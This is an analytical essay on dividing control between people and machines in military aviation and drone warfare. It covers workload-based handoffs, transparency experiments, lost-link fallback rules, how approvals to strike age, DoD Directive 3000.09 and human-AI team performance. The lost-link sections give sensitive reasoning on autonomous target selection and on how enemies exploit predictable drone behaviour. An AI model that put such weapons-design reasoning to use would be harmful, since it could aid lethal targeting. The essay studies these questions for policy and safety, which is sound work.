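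Some of this knowledge can come from better displays, and some has to come from training. In earlier Berlin experiments that Manzey and colleagues cite, between 21% and 75% of people followed an aid's wrong diagnosis. People who had seen the aid fail during training were less inclined to accept its diagnoses without checking them. The *Vincennes* inquiry suggested something similar for crews, with the Navy's live missile exercises including target drones that fly like airliners and transmit airliners' codes.

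Such exercises need to include both false alarms and real attacks, along with clues that distinguish them, such as a busy air route, a failed transponder or a track that begins over a friendly airfield. A crew that practises only with false alarms will learn to doubt every alarm, and may then hesitate when it has a minute or less to fire at a real missile. If it practises only with real attacks, as Patriot crews largely did, it will shoot at whatever the computer classifies as a missile.

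## How control should pass between person and machine

Exercises can teach a crew when to rely on a machine, but a crew that needs no help at noon may need it at three in the morning. Adaptive automation changes how much the machine does as the operator's condition changes. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the system monitors the operator's body, behaviour and tasks to estimate a state such as overload or fatigue. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the system moves a task to the machine or back to the person.

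People holding any of the three views of battlefield autonomy can use an estimate of an officer's workload. Those who want humans to keep the judgement could let the machine take over flying or radio calls to give the officer time to think about a strike. Those who want machines to decide more could let it choose targets as well once the officer falls behind. Sceptics could use the estimate to slow the flow of proposals to an overloaded reviewer.

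### One cycle in a cockpit

Suppose a helicopter pilot is searching for the lost convoy at night. He is flying, managing fuel, answering two radios and watching for warning lights. Software scores his workload from 0 to 100. It classifies him as overloaded above a red line at 70 and as having too little to do below a green line at 40.

In a voluntary handoff, the operator chooses whether to give a task to the software, while in a forced handoff the software takes it without his approval. For example, suppose both radios call at once and the operator's workload score rises from 62 to 76. The software calculates which task would relieve him most and lights a red switch for fuel management. He presses it to hand the task over, his score drops to 61, and he answers the calls. When his score later falls below 40, the switch turns green and he takes fuel management back.

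The estimate can be wrong, because turbulence may raise his heart rate, or darkness may widen his pupils, without any increase in his workload. Suppose he is coping well for 220 minutes of a four-hour flight. A detector that checks him once a minute and wrongly flags 5% of those minutes will raise 11 false alarms. If handoffs are voluntary, he has to glance at each alarm and decide whether to hand over. If they are forced, he may find fuel flowing from a tank he did not choose and have to work out why.

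Tasks can also bounce back and forth. With a single threshold at 70, the software would take the fuel task when the score was 76, give it back when the score fell to 61, and take it again when the score returned to 76. If it checked every five seconds, the task would change hands 12 times a minute. Two thresholds prevent this if the gap between them is bigger than the load of the task that moves. Here the fuel task adds 15 points and the gap is 30, so moving the task does not trigger its return. Thresholds at 70 and 65 would be too close together.

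Real estimates also fluctuate, so a designer might have the system wait for several high readings in a row before shifting any control. That reduces false alarms too, but a pilot who really is overloaded waits longer for help.

### What the body gives away

The US Army hopes to run such systems from sensors that pilots wear. For *Physiological Monitoring Under Varied Conditions of Workload and Fatigue*, Kelley, Vogl and colleagues (2026) kept 11 Army helicopter pilots awake for 34 hours to find out what the sensors could detect. One pilot withdrew midway, leaving ten complete sets of data. The researchers recorded heart activity, brain activity and eye measurements during five tasks, ranging from naming colours to flying a full-motion Black Hawk simulator.

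The pilots' pupils shrank as they tired in all five tasks, by about 0.3 to 0.4 millimetres in a desktop simulation of cockpit jobs. Heart rate changed in three of the tasks, including the simulated flights. In the desktop simulation, it was about seven beats a minute lower at around five in the morning than the evening before. Heart rate rose again by late that morning, after six more hours awake, so it probably followed the body clock more than the time awake.

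Overload was much harder to detect. Kelley and colleagues varied the workload in four of the tasks, and body signals responded in only two. In the simulated flights, no signal showed an overall difference between hard and easy conditions. The researchers acknowledge that the hard flights may not have been hard enough. But in the desktop simulation, extra work had large effects on the pilots' performance and their own ratings of workload, and only small effects on two of the body signals.

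Earlier research found that pupils widen under heavy workload and shrink with fatigue. If the two effects were equally large, a tired, overloaded pilot would have the same pupil size as a rested pilot with little to do. Kelley and colleagues found no effect of workload on pupil size, so they did not see the two effects cancel out, but their result does not support using pupil size to detect overload either. They recommend combining several sensors.

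These results are averages across the group and over whole flights, but a cockpit system would have to judge one pilot at one moment. Staff also watched the sensors closely and reattached them when necessary, which they could not do in combat.

Fatigue and overload may also need opposite remedies. By the last simulated flights, the pilots had been awake for about 32 hours. The researchers saw some of them nodding off, and the pilots held their airspeed worst when the workload was low. Software that responded to sleepiness by taking tasks away could leave a pilot with even less to keep him awake.

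Automation can detect some pilot trouble without body sensors. Kelley and colleagues found that performance was the most reliable sign of both fatigue and workload. Missed radio calls and drifting altitude could therefore trigger help, although by then the pilot is already making mistakes.

Body monitoring also carries social risks. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on the ethics of teams of people and drone swarms, warns that operators often cannot see why a task has moved or how the software has interpreted their body data. Models trained on neurotypical people may misread others. Commanders could start using the data to decide promotions or fitness for duty, and soldiers are poorly placed to refuse. A pilot who thinks a reading that shows drowsiness could end his career has a reason to loosen the chest strap. The paper therefore calls for strict limits on how organisations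 use the data. Deleting the data after each flight would be a simple limit, but accident investigators would want to keep it.

### The case for machines that explain themselves

When a task passes between person and machine, the operator needs to know what the machine is now doing. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army report, proposes a model for this based on Endsley's three levels of awareness. A display can show what the machine is doing and intends to do, why, and what it expects to happen. A drone over the bridge road might display "returning to the junction", "vehicle type uncertain, fuel sufficient", and "70% chance of identification within six minutes".

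Chen and colleagues expected extra information to increase the operator's workload, because there is more to read. They thought showing only the machine's plan and its expected outcome might be enough when time is short. They also expected that explanations would not always raise trust, since a person who can see that a machine is unreliable should trust it less.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an early experiment that gave better results than predicted. People directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles while software recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Everyone did eight missions at each of three levels of explanation. In three of the eight, the software was wrong because of outside information such as intelligence or the commander's intent. With more explanation,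 people performed better and trusted the software more, without responding more slowly or reporting more workload.

The better performance is more persuasive than the rise in trust, which is not a benefit in itself because the software was wrong equally often at every level. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* by Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), which summarized this line of research a year later, reported that performance had consistently improved as machines became more transparent.

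Other results from the same Army group were already less consistent. In one experiment in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), showing the software's reasoning made people less complacent, but adding further, ambiguous information made them more complacent. A second experiment showed little effect.

### Twenty-four aviators and four kinds of handoff

Vogl and colleagues tested explanations and handoffs together. In a desktop simulator, 24 Army aviators averaging about 2,600 flight hours tracked a target, managed fuel, answered radio calls and watched for warning lights. The automation could take over any of these tasks and did each about as well as a novice, scoring around 80%.

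Each aviator flew four ten-minute sessions. In two, a panel showed his estimated workload and the thresholds for moving tasks, and let him adjust how the system made its decisions. In the other two, he saw only the switches. In each pair, one session had voluntary handoffs and the other had forced handoffs, in which he could neither refuse a change nor make one himself.

Vogl and colleagues triggered the handoffs with a computer model that calculated workload from the mix of tasks at each moment. They didn't use body signals because they consider the technology for measuring them unready, and using the model let them study the handoffs without also testing the sensors.

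The effect sizes are on a scale from 0 to 1 and show roughly how much of the variation in scores is associated with a design feature, after allowing for differences between aviators. The panel had an effect of 0.35 on workload and 0.29 on situation awareness, and the researchers conclude that it made both worse. The handoff method had an effect of 0.58 on awareness and 0.34 on trust, and both were higher with voluntary handoffs. The panel did not clearly affect trust, and the handoff method by itself did not clearly affect workload.

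The average scores in their report support some of these conclusions better than others:

| | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Foreseeing what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
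| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |

Understanding was clearly better with voluntary handoffs, averaging 0.84 against 0.64 with forced ones. The panel lowered it by less, from 0.78 to 0.70. But the table also shows that aviators with the panel were better at foreseeing what came next and at multitasking, and the report's text contradicts it on both points. Either the text or the table, including its scoring notes, must be wrong. Until the researchers resolve this contradiction, the claim that the panel raised workload is doubtful, because multitasking efficiency showed by far the largest single effect behind it. The aviators also rated all four combinations about equally demanding.

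The benefit of voluntary handoffs is better supported, though it may be smaller than it looks. To test their understanding, participants were asked, among other things, which tasks the machine had recently been doing, and people who have pressed the switches themselves will remember that more easily. They also did much better on the radio task, but perhaps only because they could choose to hand it to a machine that scored about 80%.

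The evidence on trust comes mainly from eye movements. Aviators looked at the automated fuel task about half as much when handoffs were voluntary. Vogl and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but it could also be complacency. The trust questionnaires showed no significant difference. Because the automation was about equally reliable throughout, the experiment could not test whether trust followed reliability.

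Vogl and colleagues advise designers to leave explanations off by default when aircrew are busy, and to offer them in training or on request. They want aircrew to start or confirm each handoff, except in emergencies such as an imminent collision, when the system could force one. In that case, they want the display to give a clear reason and the pilot to have a quick way to take control back. Their advice about confirming handoffs has firmer support than their advice about explanations.

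### Why explanations help in some tasks

Even if the panel added to workload, this would not contradict the earlier experiment with unmanned vehicles. Mercado's participants had to choose between two plans, and the explanations were directly relevant to that choice. Vogl's aviators had to turn off a warning light within five seconds while steering, listening to the radio and balancing fuel. Their panel mostly explained why the software had classified them as busy, which would not help them do any of those tasks.

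The panel also took up space on the screen and came with settings to adjust, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the clutter. A single line beside the switch, such as "fuel: two radio calls waiting", might explain the handoff with much less clutter.

The experiment had 24 aviators, each of whom tried every combination. By a standard calculation, that gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, so the experiment could detect a large effect but easily miss a smaller one. More aviators would not fix its other limits. It used one desktop simulator, one kind of panel and ten-minute sessions, and nobody was in danger. The results justify testing voluntary handoffs in aircraft, as Vogl and colleagues propose, but not yet making them a rule for every cockpit or headquarters.

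### What it takes to answer a prompt

A preliminary study on STAR-SKY, a new French-led testbed that simulates strike missions in a Rafale fighter, also supports asking the pilot before an AI takes over. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer et al., 2026) reports that pilots' performance averaged 64% when they flew without help, 81% with an autopilot they could switch on, and 89% with an AI that offered to take over and waited for them to accept or refuse.

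Paul and colleagues give no number of participants and no significance tests. Pilots missed 33%, 12.5% and 8.3% of strikes in the three modes, which would fit eight, three and two misses out of 24. If there were only 24 strikes in each mode, pilots missed just one fewer with the AI than with the autopilot. The AI could also fly the aircraft to its next objective, so it differed from the autopilot in how much it helped as well as in how control was handed over. The testbed is valuable for the experiments it makes possible. Its designers plan to adjust the division of work to fatigue, trust and workload, and may let the AI act without the pilot's approval when time is very short.

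Responding to a machine is a task, and people can be bad at it. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters*, Hurault, Jarry and colleagues (2026) had 40 French military aircrew fly low over terrain in virtual reality while judging whether drones had described target positions correctly. Half of the descriptions were wrong. At first the aircrew misjudged about half of the descriptions, which is about as well as they would have done by guessing.

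Eighteen of the aircrew then practised for 45 minutes. A day later they were wrong 25% of the time and took 6.0 seconds to answer instead of 7.5. The others, who had not practised, were still wrong 43% of the time. Deciding whether to hand over control of the fuel is probably easier than judging a target's position, but if that decision also took six seconds, a prompt every 30 seconds would take a fifth of a pilot's time.

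### When the pilot is too tired to ask

Voluntary handoffs work best when the operator can tell that he needs help. A badly tired operator may not be able to tell, and a pilot who has fallen asleep will not see a red switch. Vogl's aviators had slept an average of 7.6 hours the night before and said they were alert, so their results do not show how well voluntary handoffs work for exhausted crews. However, a system that takes over without the pilot's consent may act on a false alarm and confuse a capable pilot.

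One solution is for the pilot to agree to the handoff before take-off, while he is still rested. He could allow the machine to hold height and heading if he does not answer a prompt within ten seconds, and forbid it to fire a weapon without him. A helicopter that is 200 feet up and sinking at 300 feet a minute reaches the ground in 40 seconds, so if the prompt came at that height, the machine would still have 30 seconds to level off. The pilot would need to be able to cancel the takeover with one press, in case he was silent only because he was busy landing.

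The same rule would not suit a request to fire, where silence should usually count as a refusal. Silence may also be due to a failed link rather than the operator, and a failed link calls for different rules.

The sensors may be most useful when asking the pilot for consent is least reliable. Kelley's results suggest that they detect fatigue far better than overload, and a rested but overloaded pilot can often ask for help. Fatigue also builds up over hours, so the system would not need to judge it second by second. Once a pilot has been awake for 20 hours, the system could wait five seconds for an answer instead of ten, and alert the co-pilot at the same time.

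Neither Army experiment tested such a scheme, because Vogl's aviators were rested and Kelley's had no adaptive automation. Repeating Vogl's four combinations with pilots who had been awake all night would show whether asking pilots first still works when they are exhausted.

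## What a machine should do when it loses contact

An operator who does not answer a prompt may be asleep, or the answer may not be getting through. The machine often cannot tell which, but it has to do something, even if it only hovers. Designers and officers have to choose that behaviour beforehand, and their choice depends on how the link has failed, because an operator with a delayed picture can still do things that an operator with no picture cannot.

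### What each kind of failure takes from the operator

Chen, Haas and Barnes (2007), in *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots*, expected remote control to remain an important fallback even for robots that can run themselves. They warned that operators lose awareness of a robot's surroundings because they work at a distance from it. Delay makes this worse because the operator steers by an old picture and sees the result of each correction late.

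Even short delays can make people slower and less accurate. In 1993 Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware had people point at targets on a screen and found that a lag of 225 milliseconds increased the time they took by 64% and more than tripled their errors. When the delay reaches about a second, people tend to stop steering continuously and instead make a small movement, wait to see the result, and move again, as William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan observed with remote-controlled arms in the 1960s. If a task needs ten corrections of one second each, a two-second delay after each one lengthens it from 10 seconds to 30. A ground robot can wait between corrections, but a winged drone flying at 100 km/h travels 56 metres during each two-second delay.

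Delay also limits how fast an operator can safely drive. Suppose he can make out an obstacle 50 metres ahead, takes one second to react, and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. If the video takes d seconds in total to reach him and his command to travel back, he can stop in time only if his speed v, in metres per second, satisfies v(1 + d) + v²/10 ≤ 50. Without delay he can drive at about 64 km/h, and with a two-second delay at about 43 km/h. A vehicle that brakes for obstacles by itself avoids most of this loss, and it can do so without any authority over weapons.

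Low bandwidth limits how much detail can be sent. A compressed photograph of 50 kilobytes takes 40 seconds to cross a link that carries 10,000 bits a second, and a vehicle at 60 km/h travels 667 metres in that time. A text message of 100 characters takes less than a tenth of a second. A person or program at the far end must therefore choose what to send, and on the bridge road the operator left out his doubt about the armour. Software that sends "armour 60%, truck 40%" with a small picture of one vehicle would use slightly more bandwidth and leave the commander much better informed.

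When contact is intermittent, the operator can no longer choose when to step in. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) work out how many robots one person can manage using "neglect tolerance", which describes how well a robot keeps working while its operator attends to something else. If each robot needs one minute of attention and then works acceptably for nine minutes alone, one operator can look after ten of them in turn.

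A robot that tolerates nine minutes of neglect should also tolerate a short break in the link, but a jammer can cut off all ten of an operator's robots at once. After a nine-minute outage, every robot needs attention, and the operator reaches the last one nine minutes after the link returns. By then it has gone 18 minutes without help, twice as long as it can tolerate. An operator who expects jamming should therefore supervise fewer machines than the calculation for a good link allows.

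A failing link can also deliver orders late. If an officer approves a strike at 2:30 and the radio stores the message until 2:40, the machine may treat the approval as new. Each approval should carry an expiry time so that the machine can discard it if it arrives too late. An order to cease fire should not expire, because obeying it late is usually better than ignoring it.

When contact is lost completely, the operator can no longer cancel the attack, and he may not know whether the machine fired, crashed or landed in a field. If he assumes it missed, he may send a second drone against a target the first has already destroyed, just as people are gathering to help the wounded.

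### Stop, return, wait, continue or choose again

Each possible response to a lost link relies on a judgement that somebody made while the link still worked.

| Behaviour | Human judgement it relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A halted machine will do no harm there | It blocks the only road, or the enemy captures it |
| Return | The route and landing place will still be safe | Jammed navigation sends it astray, or the enemy follows it to its crew |
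| Wait | The link will come back before the battery runs low | The enemy keeps jamming |
| Continue to a target a person chose | The target is still the right one, and the harm to others is still acceptable | The crew surrenders, civilians arrive, or the software starts following another vehicle |
| Choose a new target | The limits set beforehand suit whatever may turn up | A friendly or civilian vehicle fits the description |

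A designer can combine waiting with returning home. Suppose a reconnaissance drone loses contact with 40 minutes of battery left, needs 15 to fly home and keeps five in reserve. It can wait 20 minutes for contact to resume before it has to return. If accidental outages last five minutes on average and are equally likely to end at any moment, about 98% of them will end within that time. However, an enemy who knows the battery's capacity can force the drone to return by jamming for 21 minutes.

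Predictable behaviour also helps the enemy in other ways. If drones always turn back when they lose contact, the enemy can protect a target by placing a jammer beside it. If they choose new targets instead, jamming cuts off the one person who might have recognised a decoy, and the enemy can put out decoys for the drones to attack. An army could keep its fallback rules secret, but its own air defenders need to know them, or they may shoot at a drone that comes home unannounced.

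The right behaviour also changes during a flight. If the link fails on the way out, before anyone has picked a target, little is lost if an armed drone returns. If it fails one second before impact, the operator would hardly have had time to cancel the strike even over a working link, so letting the drone continue gives up almost no human control. If it fails between those two moments, a drone that continues is acting on an approval that gets older as it flies.

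### How an approval ages

A vehicle driving at 60 km/h moves 33 metres during a two-second delay and 10 kilometres in ten minutes. If the drone has lost sight of it and it can drive in any direction, the area that might contain it grows with the square of the time. Suppose that similar vehicles are scattered at random across the countryside, one for every ten square kilometres on average:

| Time since the drone last saw the vehicle | Farthest it can have gone | Area it could be in | Chance that the area contains another such vehicle |
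|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 33 metres | 0.003 km² | Less than 0.1% |
| 20 seconds | 333 metres | 0.35 km² | 3% |
| 1 minute | 1 km | 3.1 km² | 27% |
| 10 minutes | 10 km | 314 km² | Almost 100% |

An officer can keep that chance below 5% by limiting the drone's search to about 24 seconds. The drone can search for longer if the vehicle has to keep to a road. With one similar vehicle for every 20 kilometres of road, the limit is about half a minute if the vehicle could have turned round and about a minute if it could not.

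A drone that keeps the vehicle in view doesn't have to find it again, but the approval to strike still becomes less reliable over time, because the vehicle may stop beside a house or pick up wounded men. The same is true of approvals to strike buildings, even though buildings don't move, as the school in Minab showed.

The commander who feared killing his own drivers needed a probability above 80% before he fired. Suppose he was 95% sure of a target when he approved it, and the chance that the situation is unchanged halves every hour. After 15 minutes the probability that the target is still valid has fallen to about 80%, and the approval should lapse. If he was only 85% sure, it should lapse after about five minutes. For tanks dug in on a hillside, the chance might halve every ten hours instead, so an approval given at 95% would last about two and a half hours. Nobody knows these rates exactly,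 but an army could estimate them by checking its records for how often a second look at a target contradicted the first.

### Limits on time, area and target

If a machine may choose its own targets after losing contact, the time limit on that permission depends on the area. Suppose that at ten in the evening the nearest friendly vehicle whose route the officer cannot vouch for is 20 kilometres by road from her zone. At 60 km/h it could arrive in 20 minutes, so until then she knows that any vehicle in the zone is not one of hers. In general, she can be sure for D/v, where D is the distance to the nearest such vehicle and v is its top speed. Her actual authorisation lasted until dawn, perhaps eight hours. A truck could travel 480 kilometres in that time, so knowing where her own side was at ten would not protect the convoy.

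She could instead give a permission that lapses after 20 minutes unless she renews it. While the link works, she renews it each time she has checked where the friendly vehicles are. When the link fails, the weapon stops choosing targets within 20 minutes. But an enemy who can jam the link for longer than that can then drive armour to the bridge, so she has to decide whether losing the bridge would be worse than hitting the convoy.

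The type of target matters because some things have more harmless lookalikes than others. The expected number of wrongful strikes is the number of harmless vehicles entering the zone each hour, multiplied by the hours the permission lasts and by the share of those vehicles the software mistakes for targets. With six harmless vehicles an hour, an eight-hour night and an error rate of 1%, the officer should expect about 0.5 wrongful strikes, or about five if mist raises the error rate to 10%. Limiting the permission to 20 minutes lowers the expected number to 0.02 in clear weather and 0.2 in mist.

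She can lower it further by narrowing "armoured vehicle" to "tank", or by withdrawing permission when the camera can't see past a set distance. A limit of two shots would cap the damage if she has the error rate wrong, since a weapon that misidentifies one truck in a convoy will probably misidentify the other four.

### Terminal guidance and fibre-optic drones in Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine have put some of these choices into practice. They use large numbers of first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. The link often fails in the last seconds of an attack, because jammers stand near valuable targets and hills and trees block the signal as the drone descends. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it even if the link fails. A drone that loses its link 500 metres from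 the target while flying at 90 km/h arrives 20 seconds later.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. She wrote that crews then needed one or two drones for a task instead of eight or nine. The two claims roughly agree, since a 15% success rate means an average of almost seven drones per hit and a 75% rate means 1.3.

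These are wartime estimates, not the results of a controlled trial. If the best crews got the new drones first, or used them on easier days, part of the improvement was due to the crews or the days. The success rate before autonomous navigation is also uncertain. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute in London estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. If the remaining 20 to 40% is the right baseline, autonomous navigation multiplied the success rate by about two to four, compared with up to eight on Bondar's figures. Jammers and guidance software have both changed since. The figures also don't show how often the software followed the wrong vehicle, which matters more to control than the number of hits.

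Even so, a large improvement is plausible, and the pilots still chose the targets. This weakens the argument that jamming forces armies to let machines choose them.

Fibre-optic drones stay connected to the pilot the whole way. The drone unreels a thin glass cable that carries video to the pilot and commands back, and radio jammers cannot affect it. The cable also gives the pilot clear video with little delay, since a signal travels 20 kilometres through it in about a ten-thousandth of a second. Russian forces began using such drones in 2024, and Ukrainian forces followed. By 2025, spools of ten to twenty kilometres were common.

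The cable can snag on trees or snap in a sharp turn, its weight reduces the explosives or batteries the drone can carry, and the enemy can sometimes follow it back towards the crew. Each drone also generally needs its own pilot, so an army gets none of the savings that Crandall and colleagues' approach offers. Because cables break, the drone still needs a rule for total loss of contact.

On the bridge road, the drone was watching trucks 15 kilometres from the bridge, within reach of a 20-kilometre spool of cable. The cable would have given its operator continuous video instead of a one-line text summary. But it would not have restored contact with the convoy, whose transponder was still jammed, and tree cover and mist would still have hidden most of the features that distinguish a truck from a tank.

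### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's directive once addressed lost links directly. Its 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected.

The current text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no such sentence. Its glossary still lists communications degradation as a possible cause of failure, and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the list repeats the one from 2012. Under the same entry, minimising failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". A designer therefore cannot treat holding fire as the response to every lost link.

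The general rule about time and area remains. A weapon that cannot stay within its commander's limits must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input", and it cannot obtain input without a link, so it has to stop. A weapon that loses contact inside its limits may carry on. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the limit on area is new and that the Pentagon can no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The rule sets no maximum, though, so eight hours and five kilometres of road could be acceptable if they matched what the officer intended.

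The old prohibition partly survives in the way the directive classifies weapons. A drone that homes in on a target its operator selected is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. This category includes terminal guidance of the kind used in Ukraine. A drone designed to choose a new target whenever its link fails has an autonomous mode, and Scharre explains that the 2023 wording requires a review of any weapon with such a mode, apart from certain defensive and non-lethal ones. The Pentagon has replaced a design rule with a review by senior officials, who can approve such weapons. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

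Homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch also count as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that maximise the likelihood that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. This condition becomes harder to meet as the sighting of the target gets older. A missile that searches a circle one kilometre across for a tank seen 20 seconds ago may well satisfy it. If the missile is launched ten minutes late, the tank could be ten kilometres away and another vehicle could be inside the circle.

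The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, including wire-guided ones. A fibre-optic drone that a pilot steers all the way seems exempt too, since its cable serves the same purpose as the wire. If its designers added software that picks targets after the cable breaks, the drone would no longer be purely hand-guided.

Supervised defences have a different weakness, because they are exempt from senior review on the grounds that an operator can step in and stop them. According to Scharre, the 2012 rules required people to be in the same place as such a weapon so that they could, for example, shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version lets them supervise it over a network. If that network fails while the weapon is in automatic mode, the weapon loses the supervision that justified its exemption, and there may be nobody nearby to shut it down. Requiring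 the weapon to leave automatic mode when it loses contact with its supervisor would solve this, but an attacker could then switch off a base's defences by jamming the network. Keeping one person close enough to shut the weapon down by hand avoids both problems.

President Trump's order to revise the directive gave the Pentagon a chance to restore an explicit lost-link rule. Michael Horowitz, whom the Pentagon had asked to update the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that the current version was written to adapt to new technology. In War on the Rocks in 2025, he argued that American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, which makes autonomous weapons more important. He wants people to focus on the judgement used to authorise force before launch, since even existing weapons lack continuous human oversight. He is right that nobody can recall an artillery shell,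 but a shell lands within a minute or so, while a drone that circles for hours may act on a judgement that was sound at launch and no longer is.

### Acting on a commander's intent

Armies already use mission command to guide subordinates who are cut off, and Hepworth and colleagues take it as their model for machines. They trace it back some 150 years to the Prussian army's *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics. NATO has made it the alliance's overall philosophy of command. The essential part is the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and desired end state. Australian doctrine, which they quote, describes the accompanying orders as "what not how".

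An officer who sets limits for a weapon seems to do much the same. She states a purpose, accepts a level of risk and lets the machine act without further approval. On the bridge road, her intent might be to keep enemy armour off the bridge until friendly infantry has withdrawn across it. Her limits put this in terms that software can apply, by allowing the weapon to attack any armoured vehicle on the last five kilometres of road until dawn.

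Suppose the infantry finishes withdrawing at three in the morning, two hours early, and the brigade's own tanks then come down the same road as a rearguard. A lieutenant beside the road with a dead radio would see the infantry leave. He might conclude that his task was over, or at least wonder whose tanks were coming and look more closely before firing. The machine's limits would still be in force, and the tanks would be armoured vehicles on the right stretch of road. The machine could therefore fire on them without breaking any of its instructions, even though doing so would defeat the purpose of those instructions.

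A current language model could be less literal. Given the intent of the order as well as its limits, it could infer that the order is pointless once the infantry has left. But it would need evidence that the infantry has left, and a camera pointed up the road will not show the bridge. It would also miss a ceasefire announced by radio. The lieutenant could miss the announcement too, but he can walk to the next position and ask, or stop a passing driver.

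Hepworth and colleagues list four functions of mission command: establishing intent, assigning roles, setting rules, and monitoring the situation and its progress. A commander can complete the first three before the link fails. Monitoring depends on contact unless the subordinate takes it over, and under Australian doctrine the subordinate should do so. That doctrine describes disciplined initiative as a duty, so a lieutenant who keeps following an order that no longer makes sense has failed in that duty.

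The advantage of a human subordinate over a machine is that he may notice when an order has stopped making sense, though he will not always do so. On the day of Waterloo, Grouchy's officers heard the guns, and at least one urged him to march towards them, but he kept to his orders to follow the Prussians.

Trust in a machine also works differently from trust in a subordinate. In the Australian account, trust between commander and subordinates depends on competence at the task in hand. A commander who has trained with a lieutenant for a year has some idea of what he will do in a situation they have never discussed. Tests give her a similar idea of what a machine will do, but only in situations that resemble the tests. A battle that has moved beyond what the orders anticipated may not resemble them.

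An officer can lessen the problem by telling the machine which facts her intent depends on. For the bridge, these might be that the infantry is still on the far side, that no friendly armour is due on the road, and that the battle is still going on. A beacon with the infantry could send a short coded signal every few minutes, and the weapon would hold fire if the signal stopped arriving. The enemy could jam the beacon too, so she would again have to choose between a weapon that stops firing when jammed and one that fires on old information. She would also have to think of the right facts at ten in the evening, and orders that go wrong often depend on a fact that nobody thought to write down.

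## Do people and machines decide better together than apart?

An officer who sets limits for a machine shares a decision with it, and armies often justify this by saying that AI augments people. That claim can mean two things, which *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls human augmentation and human-AI synergy. Human augmentation means that a person decides better with a machine than without it. Human-AI synergy means that the pair decides better than either the person or the machine alone.

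A pair can do better than the person alone (augmentation) without doing better than both the person and the machine alone (synergy). Suppose a person correctly labels 70 of 100 vehicles as trucks or armour, a machine correctly labels 85, and the two together manage 80. The pair gets ten more right than the person alone but five fewer than the machine alone. An army whose rules require a person to decide is therefore better off with the pair, but one that is free to let the machine decide would do better with the machine alone, if it cared only about correct labels.

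The pair's score depends on how the person settles disagreements. Suppose that, out of 100 vehicles, both are right about 60, only the person is right about ten, only the machine is right about 25, and both are wrong about five. If the person always knew whose label to accept in the 35 cases where they disagree, the pair would score 95. To match the machine's score of 85, he has to choose correctly in 25 of those cases. If the pair scores 80, he has chosen correctly in 20, which is slightly better than chance.

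### Why pairs fall short of the better partner

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations, which makes scores on different tasks comparable. On average, human-machine pairs scored 0.64 standard deviations above people working alone, which would put the average pair ahead of roughly 74% of those people. But the pairs averaged 0.23 standard deviations below whichever partner did better alone.

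The results depended heavily on which partner was stronger. Pairs beat the people by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where it was better. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People got 55% of the reviews right alone and 69% with the AI, which was four points below the AI alone. They got 81% of the birds right alone and 90% with the AI.

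Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. That is plausible, but people and the AI may also have made different mistakes when classifying the birds, which would have let each correct more of the other's mistakes.

Part of the average shortfall may be a statistical artefact. The partner who scores higher has probably had some luck, so the score overstates that partner's ability. If two partners are equally good and each score has a standard error of 0.2, the higher score will be about 0.11 too high on average. Luck matters less when one partner is much stronger, so it probably explains little of the large loss when the AI was better.

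In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an officer approves a proposed target. Most of the AI predated today's language models. The same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35. Without the outlying experiments, the shortfall was 0.20.

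Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helped people but not whether the people improved on the AI alone. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it lags behind the newest models.

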